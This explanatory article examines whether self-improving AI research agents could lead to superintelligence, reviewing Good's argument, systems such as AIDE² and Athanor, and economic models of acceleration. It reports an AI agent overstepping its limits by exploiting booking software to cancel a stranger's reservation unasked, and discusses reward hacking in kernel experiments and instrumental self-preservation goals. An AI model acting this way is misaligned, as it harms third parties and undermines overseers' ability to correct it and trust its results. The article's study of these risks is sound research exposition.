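# Could AI research agents lead to superintelligence, and must safety be built into their design?

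## Superintelligence, research agents and the demand for safety built in

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would far exceed the best human minds in nearly all intellectual work. A research agent is an AI system that proposes scientific ideas, runs experiments, reads the results and decides what to try next, with little human direction. Some AI researchers think that research agents, which already exist, could lead to superintelligence because they can work on AI itself, and their findings can be used to build better research agents. Some of these researchers also argue that if such systems could outgrow their makers' ability to correct them, safety has to come from how people train and build them, since later fixes may not hold.

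### The terms

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early definition of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. His 2014 book on the subject similarly describes a mind that thinks far better than people do "in virtually all domains of interest". A single such system would advise better than the best tax lawyer on a tax dispute and better than the best paediatrician on a feverish child.

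These definitions depend mainly on breadth. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, excludes AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, because each is superhuman in only one domain. The report also sets a higher bar than Bostrom, who compared superintelligence with individual brains. It requires a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A system could therefore meet Bostrom's definition and fall well short of the report's, so two forecasts of "superintelligence" may disagree because they define it differently.

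A system can be highly autonomous with very little intelligence. The *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a statement of research priorities in AI safety, gives the example of a robot lawn mower.

Today's AI products consist of a model and the software around it. The model is the trained network, which takes in text, pictures or sound and produces an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a product that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other components. The harness is the part of the surrounding software that gives a model its tools, memory, instructions and permissions. In a calendar assistant, for example, the harness determines whether the model can only read your appointments or can also cancel them. Some authors use a separate term, scaffold, for the code that does the planning.

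*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, counts a model as an agent when it runs in a loop with tools and memory, but not when someone simply calls it once. Suppose a company asks an agent to reduce the mistakes its spam filter makes. The agent tries a change, measures the error rate on old mail, keeps the change if the rate falls, and picks the next thing to try. An agent that works this way is a research agent, and if it is improving a language model instead of a spam filter, it is doing AI research.

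Developers make a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a large body of data, so that it follows the words "preheat the oven to" with a likely temperature. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training shapes the model's behaviour with examples and rewards. If you ask how to roast a chicken, a model that has only been pretrained may continue with similar questions, as a web page might, but after post-training it gives you a recipe. The rewards are based on which answers people prefer or on automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests.

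Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI improves the AI, or the research process, that makes the next improvement. Much of what is called recursive self-improvement is more modest. Chen and colleagues distinguish bounded self-refinement from an open-ended kind. In bounded self-refinement, a system improves against a fixed outside standard, as a student redrafts an essay to fit a marking scheme. In the open-ended kind, the system also changes the standard or the process by which it improves. Nearly all the papers in their survey concern the bounded kind.

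Misalignment means that a system pursues outcomes that differ from what its developers and users intend. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, retell a case from ABC News. An Australian man asked an AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking software did not check whether the agent had the right to cancel other people's reservations, and it tested this weakness by removing the person who was first on the list. The man moved up to third, but he had not asked the agent to remove anybody. He immediately told it to undo this, but it could not restore the reservation.

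The agent in this story need not have had goals in the sense that a person has them. According to the *Singapore Consensus 2026*, scientists still largely do not know what coherent goals or values today's leading systems have, if any, so most alignment research in practice aims at "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". Any argument about what an AI system wants therefore calls for caution, because people observe the system's behaviour and infer its goals from that.

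### Good's argument and his proviso

The idea of a runaway loop is much older than research agents. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking team, imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, the machine could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

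Good's argument for an intelligence explosion is very short. He thought the explosion was beyond question, but his premise is only that the machine could design a better one, which doesn't establish how fast improvement would be. It remains open how much better the new machine would be, how long the next one would take, and whether each improvement would be harder to find than the last.

Good also wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". According to an essay on Gizmodo, people who quote the passage often leave out this condition, along with the paper's opening sentence, in which Good says that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

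In Good's picture, the machine itself explains how to control it after it exists, so it must already be docile. The demand for safety in the design is, in effect, a demand that people work out where this docility will come from before they build the machine. An answer for the first machine might not be enough. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, and asked "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" If he was right about that, a safety property that people put into the first machine would have to survive redesign by its successors.

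Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) suggests that Good may have been the first to state the essentials of the scenario, and its quotation from him includes his condition. The book is mainly about control. Bostrom argued that a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal, and that certain instrumental goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, would be useful for almost any of them. Brundage (2015), reviewing the book for *Futures*, found it markedly clearer and more rigorous than the earlier literature.

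### The argument in seven steps

Good started from a machine that was already better than people at everything and inferred that it would be better at designing machines. The present-day argument runs in the opposite direction. It starts from agents that are good at one kind of work, AI research, and so it needs an additional step to reach all the other kinds. Different authors supply different parts of it. Put together, it goes like this:

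1. Research agents can do AI research, that is, they can find changes that make AI systems better.
2. The results improve the research agents themselves.
3. Better agents find the next improvements sooner, and the loop speeds up.
4. The gains spread from AI research to nearly all intellectual fields, and the outcome is superintelligence.
5. Systems that developers train for results may pursue outcomes that nobody intended.
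6. Attempts to correct such systems after training may fail.
7. So safety must be in the design from the start.

Each step can fail separately, for mostly unrelated reasons. Agents might carry out experiments well and still be poor researchers. Chen and colleagues name the choice of research direction as the bottleneck that keeps people involved. Agents might also do useful research without improving themselves. A year spent improving spam filters need not produce a better researcher, and the connection is direct only for research agents that rewrite themselves, such as AIDE².

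The self-improvement loop might also close and then slow down. Even for a fast agent, training runs and experiments take time, computing power and money, and Genewein and colleagues add that repeated rounds of self-improvement often level off. They leave open how much these limits would slow progress. Salvaggio (2026) is more sceptical in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. He argues that recent gains in coding come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and that these gains do not show that models are acquiring the other abilities they would need to drive their own improvement. For the same reason, the gains may not spread to all fields. A computer can tell whether a program passes its tests, but there is no comparable test for a legal settlement or a foreign policy.

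The steps about safety also have weak points. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) compare setting goals for an AI agent to writing laws. Nobody writes a law without loopholes, and people who stand to gain from a loophole work hard to find it. The comparison gives reason to expect unintended outcomes in some cases, but it doesn't show how often they would be serious or whether better training would make them rare.

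Current evidence is mixed on whether safety can be added to AI systems later. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, expects effective safety mechanisms to become harder to retrofit as AI systems become more deeply embedded in medicine, finance and defence. Yet the *Singapore Consensus 2026* judges that established methods, such as fine-tuning and monitoring, could probably have prevented some recent incidents. This suggests that late fixes can help, but it is weaker evidence about systems much more capable than the people fixing them.

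Even if late correction fails, early design might fail too. Someone who accepts the first six steps could therefore just as well conclude that nobody should build such systems.

A long argument loses force with each uncertain step, even when every step looks good. For illustration, a person who is 90% confident of each of the first six steps, given the ones before it, should be only about 53% confident (0.9⁶) of all six together. At 80% for each step, that falls to about 26%.

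The two halves of the argument, however, depend on each other less than a numbered list suggests. The gym agent was nowhere near superintelligent, and it still did something its user had not intended. Genewein and colleagues also describe three routes to superintelligence besides the loop: continued growth in computing power, models and data; new kinds of algorithm; and large groups of agents that together achieve more than any member could. Someone who thinks the loop will stall therefore has one less reason to expect superintelligence, but can't rule it out. And 26% may be enough to act on. Bengio and colleagues rest their case on the precautionary principle, which calls for caution when a harm would be extremely severe and nobody can say how likely it is.

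### Three senses of "architectural"

People who want safety built into the design often call it an architectural requirement. The term causes confusion because "architecture" in machine learning usually means the layout of a neural network, such as the transformer used in most leading models. The safety demand involves more than layout, and often doesn't involve layout at all. Two models with identical transformers can differ in everything the demand covers.

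"Architectural" sometimes refers to how developers train a model. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) uses the word for the safety bet behind Scientist AI, a proposed predictor with no goals of its own. The bet is that developers can direct growing ability toward better explanations and predictions, and away from open-ended action. In the gym class example, such a model could estimate what would happen if someone cancelled the first reservation, but its training would never have rewarded it for getting anyone a better place.

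Other authors use the word for how designers divide a system into parts with limited powers. In *Parallax* (2026), the part that reasons about actions must be unable to execute them, the part that executes them must be unable to reason about them, and an independent checker stands between the two. This follows the design of an ordinary computer's operating system, which keeps a compromised program away from the core of the machine whatever the program's code contains. If an agent proposed to cancel a stranger's reservation, the checker would refuse. *Parallax* states that rewards based on human feedback improve a model's judgements but do not constrain its actions. By that standard, a purely training-based approach would not be architectural, so the two senses of the word differ in more than emphasis.

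Lu and Bengio would put a predictor such as Scientist AI inside a larger system. The system's harness would limit tools and permissions, and there would be separate checks before any consequential action.

The most demanding sense of built-in safety is a guarantee that designers specify before they build. RESI calls for safety properties stated in advance and mechanisms whose guarantees people can analyse before deployment, on the grounds that testing can find failures but cannot show that an important class of them is absent. Its model is cryptography, where makeshift codes were repeatedly broken and patched until researchers defined security precisely and invented methods that met the definition under explicit mathematical assumptions. It is doubtful that neural networks allow anything similar. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* notes that such networks are hard to prove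 safe, and that most attempts at safety by design either avoid them or depart from the standard way of training leading models.

A guarantee also covers only what its designers thought to specify. The gym could use software with a proof that no request from one customer's agent can cancel another customer's reservation. The proof would not cover an agent that wrote to the three people ahead in the queue and persuaded them not to come.

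## How an AI research agent rewrites and improves itself

Several systems described in 2026 carry out one or both of the argument's first two steps on a small scale, by improving AI systems, the research agents themselves, or both. The systems differ in what they change, and only some of the changes make the agent a better researcher. Others just make it cheaper or faster.

### What there is to improve

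In the simplest case, a model rereads its own answer and revises it. Chen and colleagues cite the finding that models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying can make an answer worse. Revision is more reliable when an external check, such as a program's test suite, shows where the error is. Even then, the model itself doesn't change, so fixing a bug in one program doesn't make it better at writing the next.

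The survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separates this kind of revision from changes that persist. Persistent changes can alter the harness, the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the environment in which the agent practises, or the "improver", the mechanism that proposes, tests and selects changes.

The harness is the easiest of these to change. It consists of ordinary text and code, so an agent that can write software can edit it. According to *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper on skills for robots and other embodied agents, people who work on software agents now use "recursive self-improvement" for loops in which an agent edits its harness while the model stays frozen. An early example was STOP, a 2024 program that improves other programs and was given its own code as input. According to *Dalek* (2026), STOP's average performance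 rose over successive rounds when it ran on GPT-4 and fell when it ran on weaker models.

Changing the weights takes more computation, because every experiment is a training run that may occupy chips for hours. The agent learns whether its idea worked only when the run ends. Agents can now post-train small models by themselves.

The model runs on infrastructure, which consists of chips and the software that spreads work across them. Liu and colleagues describe OpenRSI, which tunes the software that serves a model to its users, and InfraRSI, which tunes the settings and code of training runs on many machines at once. Both get more work out of existing chips, but neither designs new ones, which someone would also have to manufacture. More efficient computing helps every agent that uses it, but Liu and colleagues caution that a series of such efficiency gains does not show that the system has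 become better at finding them.

Good's argument depends on the improver. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* describes Duan and colleagues' five-level scale, which runs from systems that only execute improvements to systems that improve the process of improvement itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the improvement loop can run through many agents, people, automatic tests and machines, provided that the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. The loop therefore doesn't require a single program that rewrites itself in isolation.

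### The two loops of AIDE²

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI in which one research agent rewrites the code of another. The first agent changes only the harness, which is the code around the models. The models stay the same, so any gain has to come from using them better.

The inner agent does the ordinary research, such as improving the spam filter from the earlier example. It has a fixed budget in dollars for using the model and running the filter, and it hands in one version when the money runs out. The agent's code determines which version it builds on, what it remembers from earlier attempts and which version it hands in, so rewriting the code can change all three. The real tasks were of three kinds: training models to reach a target, finding good approximate solutions to hard puzzles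 like those in programming contests, and improving the prompts and control code of other AI systems.

While it works, the inner agent sees only a public score, such as the filter's error rate on one pile of old mail. After it hands in its solution, AIDE² scores that solution on private data that the agent has never seen. The agent's grade is the mean of these private scores:

g(a) = (1/T) Σ rₜ

Here T is the number of tasks and rₜ is the private score of the solution agent a submits for task t. An agent with private scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 on three tasks would get a grade of 0.7. Because results vary between attempts, AIDE² runs each task several times and averages the scores.

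The outer agent does the same kind of job one level up. It reads the earlier inner agents' code and grades, then proposes a rewrite of the best one so far. AIDE² runs the rewritten agent on all the tasks, with the same budgets. The rewritten agent becomes the starting point for the next proposal only if its grade is higher than the best so far.

The split between public and private scores keeps the outer loop from rewarding the wrong thing. If there were only one pile of mail, an inner agent could get a perfect score by blocking every sender who had sent spam in that pile. This would be of little use on new mail, but the outer loop would favour agents that were good at such tricks. Something similar did happen. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that ran well enough to be graded had beaten the incumbent on the public score, so a loop that used that score would have kept them.

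The fixed budget prevents another shortcut, spending more, which would otherwise be the easiest way for an agent to get better results.

Part of any rise in the private grade is likely to be luck, because the outer agent sees the grade after every proposal and AIDE² keeps the highest of about a hundred noisy grades. Srikanth and colleagues therefore don't treat the rise as evidence that the gains carry over to other work, which they tested separately.

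### The eight-day run

The main run lasted eight days. The outer agent used Claude Opus 4.7, and the inner agents used Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper model that did about as well on these tasks within the allowed budgets. The outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and AIDE² accepted seven, the first at step 2 and the last at step 85. The best agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years got 0.749.

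That is an average gain of about 0.011 per accepted rewrite. Srikanth and colleagues regard differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as small compared with the ordinary variation between runs, so one or two of the seven gains could plausibly be due to chance.

The better evidence comes from four benchmarks not used in the selection. In the table, higher is better and the ± figures are standard errors.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Starting agent | Final agent | Human-engineered agent |
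|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | Programming-contest optimisation | 1536 ± 33 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench | Machine-learning competitions | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench | Changes to research code | 15.0% ± 0.9 | 19.9% ± 1.1 | 19.6% ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 | Physics-based weather forecasting | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The final agent did better than the starting agent on all four tests, which is good evidence that the loop found generally useful improvements. Its advantage over the human-engineered agent is less clear. The two tied on FML-Bench, and the final agent's lead on MLE-Bench is about the size of the uncertainty. Its lead on ALE-Bench is large, but the stripped-down starting agent already matched the human-engineered one there. The weather result rests on one task with three attempts per agent. The final agent found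 much the same improvement to the forecasting model every time, while the human-engineered agent found a comparable one at most once, so the gain is largely in reliability.

Before the rewrites, the agent always built on its highest-scoring solution and put the whole history of its attempts into nearly every prompt. The final agent divides its attempts among five styles of solution, from conservative to drastic, and favours the styles that have worked while still trying the others. Every five steps, it takes the best solution so far and tries to improve it in a different style. Its prompts contain a short summary of past attempts instead of the full history, which makes them between 7 and about 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark. Shorter prompts cost less, so the same budget can buy more attempts. If at least 15% of its attempts contain bugs, the agent adds the recurring error messages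 to its prompts.

These are sensible answers to problems that agent builders know well. Some of what the loop added has no effect, though. One new rule was meant to stop the agent from submitting a solution that scored high by luck, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed it over the held-out runs, it never changed the agent's choice.

A better harness can sometimes make up for a weaker model. In a further test on ALE-Bench with a budget of $20 per attempt, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 in the final harness, while Anthropic's much more expensive Claude Fable 5 scored 1796 in the starting harness. On MLE-Bench, though, Fable 5 did about equally well in both harnesses. Part of the improvement came from fixing a defect. In the $20 test, 48 of the starting agent's runs on ALE-Bench ended early because its growing prompts no longer fit in the model's context window.

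The drop in reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measured objective without doing what it was meant to capture, is the result most relevant to safety. Srikanth and colleagues had the agents write kernels, small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on graphics chips. The agents saw how fast each kernel ran by itself, and the researchers then tested the kernels in real training runs. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel had looked more than 2% faster by itself but then crashed in training or lost more than half of that advantage. The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 32% for the final one, compared with 39% for the human-engineered agent.

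The grading did not require this, so the result is encouraging, but it is small. The test had 38 cases, so the rates correspond to 21, 12 and 15 of them, and the final agent's lead over the human-engineered one is three cases. The measure also counts honest work that happens to suit the test better than the training run. Nobody knows which rewrite was responsible. One candidate is a line the final agent adds whenever it asks the model for code, reminding it that hidden data will decide the score.

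### Where the loop stops

AIDE² improved the inner agent but changed almost nothing around it. Both models, the tasks, the budgets and the rule that the highest grade wins stayed fixed, as did the outer agent, which Weco's engineers had built. In Chen and colleagues' terms, this is bounded self-refinement, since the system never changed the standard of improvement.

The size of the gain is also uncertain. Srikanth and colleagues completed two more runs under the same conditions, with only two rewrites accepted in one and four in the other.

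For the loop to accelerate, the agents would have to get better at improving agents as well as at research tasks. Srikanth and colleagues tested this by giving the outer job to a discovered agent, the incumbent from the middle of the run, and comparing it with the human-engineered agent in three runs each of 50 steps from the same starting point. The average final grades were 0.780 for the discovered agent and 0.782 for the human-engineered one. The discovered agent got close to its final level after about 20 steps, while the human-engineered one took about 40. The researchers call the comparison inconclusive because each agent had only three runs. They say a decisive one would be prohibitively expensive.

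*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) provides some more favourable evidence from another system, which revises its training data, harness and model, as well as the policy that decides which of these to revise next. Liu and colleagues continued this system from the same point with and without the revised policy. The next round brought a gain of 7.2 points with it and 4.9 without it, and the total gains over five rounds were 26.2 and 20.7 points. So the policy that guides a system's improvement can itself be improved, at least in this setting. However, the gain per round shrank in both cases, which raises the question of whether such a loop speeds up or stalls.

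Every task in AIDE² also had a score that a computer could calculate, but some parts of AI research, such as choosing a direction, have no such score. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect progress across science to be similarly uneven, faster where computers can check the results than where someone has to run a clinical trial.

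Searching for improvements also takes computation. *The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) compared several methods by which agents improve their harness or skills as they work through a series of software tasks. It counted every token (a word or piece of a word) that a model read or wrote, including those used on failed attempts at improvement. The simplest method keeps a single note of at most 2,048 tokens and revises it after every four tasks in light of any failures. This method was at least as accurate as three much more elaborate ones and used on average 65.6% to 71.0% fewer tokens. The elaborate methods used between 75% and 94% of their improvement tokens to check whether changes worked. In one setting, a method called EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to recheck its old skills and 182 million on the tasks themselves.

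That comparison did not include AIDE², and a harness that many people use could justify a search that takes a lot of compute. But AIDE²'s benchmark gives each agent the same budget per attempt and does not count the 99 rewrites that led to the final agent. It is unclear whether a few well-chosen notes would have improved the agent nearly as much.

### Writing whole papers, and training models unaided

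AIDE² starts from problems that people have defined. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, which also chooses the problem. It generates ideas within a given field and drops those too close to published work, then plans and runs experiments, writes a paper, and reviews it.

In 2025 the system's developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' consent. The reviewers knew that AI had written some of the submissions, but not which ones. One of the three papers received an average score of 6.33, enough for acceptance, and the developers withdrew it as planned. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and the developers judged that none of the three papers would have met the standard of the main conference. People chose the most promising ideas and drafts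 but did not edit them. These papers are old by the standards of the field, and the developers found that the system wrote better papers with each newer generation of models.

The AI Scientist's output is hard to grade because a paper has no private score, so the developers built an automated reviewer that predicts whether a conference would accept it. On papers from 2025, the reviewer's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to accepted and rejected papers, was 66%, the same as that of human reviewers in an earlier experiment. Unlike the human reviewers, though, it erred mainly by being too lenient. It passed 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, whereas the corresponding figure for the human reviewers was 17%. If this reviewer replaced g(a), the loop would select for papers that pass a lenient review.

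Other agents train a model's weights. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 post-train a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base. Each agent had eight graphics chips, starter code and public data, but no advice on method, and could not use a stronger model as a teacher. In 104 hours, at a cost of about $12,000, the agents raised the model's average score on six kinds of task from 15.9 to 67.3. On a second set of tests that the agents did not know about, it rose from 9.2 to 48.2. The developer's own instruction-following version of the model scored 66.5 on the first set and 47.9 on the second.

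One of the agents noticed that its model often got stuck repeating itself when it always chose the most likely next word, as it had to on most of the tests. In training, the model picked its words partly at random and so rarely got stuck, so training never penalised this repetition. The agent made the model choose the most likely word in a quarter of its practice answers, and the number of loops on a small set of check questions fell from 86 to 18. The other three agents copied the change within hours.

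Zhou and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The agents combined known methods but invented none. Within the first hour, all four had settled on the same public dataset without properly comparing it with any other, and much of that data came from stronger models. Their average also depends heavily on one kind of task, multi-step action in a simulated household. Without it, their model trails the developer's by about four points on both sets of tests. The developer's best reasoning version is well ahead, at 80.5 and 63.0.

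The same kind of process can run on larger models. *A-Evolve-Training* (2026) reports a system that post-trained a model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) over several weeks without human intervention. The system's entry placed eighth of roughly 4,000 in a public contest, scoring 0.86 against 0.87 for the best human entry. It has also post-trained models with 120 and 550 billion parameters, but there was no human result at those sizes to compare them with.

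Athanor and AIDE² each lack a different half of the self-improvement loop. AIDE² rewrites research agents but cannot change the model they run on. The agents in Athanor change a model's weights, but the 4-billion-parameter model they trained is far too weak to take over the research from Claude Opus 5.5.

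## When self-improvement would speed up and when it would stall

Even if agents improved both their own code and the models they run on, progress could slow down. Each improvement makes the system better able to do research, but it also uses up one of the easier improvements, so the next one will probably take more work. Economists have a standard way of weighing these two effects, which they developed to describe innovation in whole economies.

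### The growth equation

Let A stand for the quality of AI, measured for now as efficiency, the amount of useful work that AI does on a given set of chips. Let R stand for the amount of research that goes into improving it. The growth rate of A, its percentage increase per year, is then

growth rate of A = c · R^λ · A^(−β)

where c is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra research helps. If λ were 1, twice as much research would double the growth rate. Economists usually expect it to be lower, because people who work on the same problems at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder improvements become to find as AI gets better.

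A human research staff of constant size makes slower and slower progress whenever β is above zero. But if AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers that the chips can run. R is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = k · A^(λ−β)

with a new constant k. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, slows if it is smaller, and continues at a steady exponential rate if the two are equal.

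If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the extra research from a doubling of A raises the growth rate by about 52%, and the growth rate then falls by about 29% because improvements become harder to find. The net effect is a factor of 2^0.1, or about 1.07, so each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes a year, the tenth takes a little over six months, and AI is about a thousand times as efficient after seven and a half years. With the two values swapped, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last, so the tenth takes 22 months and the thousandfold gain takes 14 years.

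A loop that slows down in this sense can still matter a great deal. With the swapped values, a human staff of constant size would need about 120 years to make the same thousandfold gain.

### Are improvements getting harder to find?

In terms of the equation, Good took for granted that λ is larger than β. The main reason to doubt this is that in fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has required substantially more research labour over time. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites 2020 work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues for this finding.

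AI research has already used up some easy gains. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, which helps only once. AI agents may also use up the easy gains faster than people do. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps you pick apples. If the robot can reach only the lower branches, adding more robots clears those branches sooner but leaves the higher apples unpicked.

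Diminishing returns alone do not settle the matter, because β can be well above zero and still smaller than λ. What counts is the ratio λ/β, which economists call the returns to research. It gives the number of times that A doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Tadepalli collects published estimates of it and adds a new one:

| Evidence | Central estimate of λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|
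| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, later estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Efficiency of AI systems (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, which favours acceleration, but only the range for language models lies entirely above it.

To calculate how fast the loop could run, Chan and colleagues average estimates from three branches of AI research. This gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, progress becomes ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half. The calculation assumes that AI does all the research and that nothing else slows progress.

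The pace in this example depends on a surprisingly high λ. At λ = 1.40, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by more than 2.6, but λ should be at most 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. The ratio of the exponents determines whether growth accelerates, and their difference determines how quickly. With the same ratio and λ = 0.6, the tenfold speed-up would take about three years.

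Estimates from the historical data could also be too high or too low. Chan and colleagues point out that computing power grew rapidly throughout the period, so the estimates may attribute to research some gains that depended on more chips. But most estimates leave out progress in post-training and in harnesses, so the true returns would be higher. Economists have tested the equation mainly on growth of a few percent a year, and here it has to describe growth many times faster.

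### More researchers or better ones

The equation treats research as a quantity, so enough mediocre researchers can replace any brilliant one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli's own model therefore separates efficiency from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Progress keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the number of AI researchers never grows.

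As before, a return above 1 is enough to meet each condition. Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability, based on the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete, and 1.07 for efficiency. At 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely above the required doubling. In a simulation that drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of the draws.

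That 49% depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, as Tadepalli stresses. The simulation is more useful for showing where the uncertainty lies. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

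The model also leaves out the computing power that AI researchers need for experiments, and counts only the computing power that runs them.

### A ceiling set by computing power

An AI researcher with a new idea for training models usually has to train something to find out whether the idea works. Research then has two inputs: thinking labour, L, and computing power for experiments, K. Economists often combine two such inputs with this formula, where each has equal weight:

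R = (½ · K^ρ + ½ · L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The number σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1, and the formula simplifies to

R = 1 / (½ · 1/K + ½ · 1/L)

If K and L both start at 1, R is also 1. If K then stays fixed while AI researchers are added, ten times the labour raises R to 1.82. A thousand times the labour raises it to just under 2, and R stays below 2 however much labour is added. A project with six months of thinking and six months of waiting for experiments behaves the same way. Instant thinking would cut it from twelve months to six, and after that only faster experiments would shorten it.

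This ceiling stops the acceleration. Once R is stuck near 2, the growth rate changes only because improvements get harder to find. With β = 0.5, each doubling of A then takes about 41% longer than the one before, however large λ is.

If σ is below 1, the pace of progress has a ceiling that depends on σ. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, calculates that with equal weights the ceiling is about six times today's pace if σ is 0.71 and 32 times if σ is 0.83. If σ is above 1, there is no ceiling, and λ > β is again enough for acceleration. If σ is exactly 1, there is also no ceiling, but with equal weights acceleration requires λ to be more than twice β. The earlier example, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, would not meet that condition.

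### One dataset, two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research. They collected 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They then looked at how computing power per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing. If companies use much more computing power per employee when staff become relatively expensive, computing power and staff are good substitutes.

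In their basic model, σ is 2.58, far above the threshold of 1. Their other model assumes that the useful input is the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs, and it gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without more large experiments.

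Both answers come from the same history. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so much more of it that wages fell as a share of their costs. That looks like replacing people with computing. But the largest training runs grew so quickly that the price of one experiment near that size rose faster than wages. If computing is measured in such experiments, companies were spending a growing share of their money on something that was getting more expensive, as buyers do when they have no good substitute.

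We cannot tell from the data which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing in most years, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training. This effectively fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they warn that the estimate near zero could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. The high estimate is also uncertain, because it fell to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing differently. They consider that result qualitatively similar, but a value below 1 implies a ceiling. With equal weights, though, that ceiling would be more than 300 times today's research input, which leaves room for a long acceleration.

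### Smaller and cheaper experiments

People who expect a rapid acceleration reply that the supply of experiments is not fixed. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. In a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson similarly argue that better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient.

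This reply works only if experiments at a fixed level of ability remain useful. If researchers have to test ideas near the size of the largest models, greater efficiency doesn't help, because companies will use the same gains to train a more capable model, and researchers will then have to run experiments near that model's size.

The pace of self-improvement therefore depends heavily on how well small experiments predict large ones. Researchers can already use very small training runs to predict some features of much larger ones. However, Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the transformer brings large gains in training runs that use a lot of computing power but relatively small gains in runs that use little. A team that tested it only on small runs could have underrated it. Likewise, the tests in Athanor could not show whether the agents' fix for repetition would help a model a hundred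 times larger.

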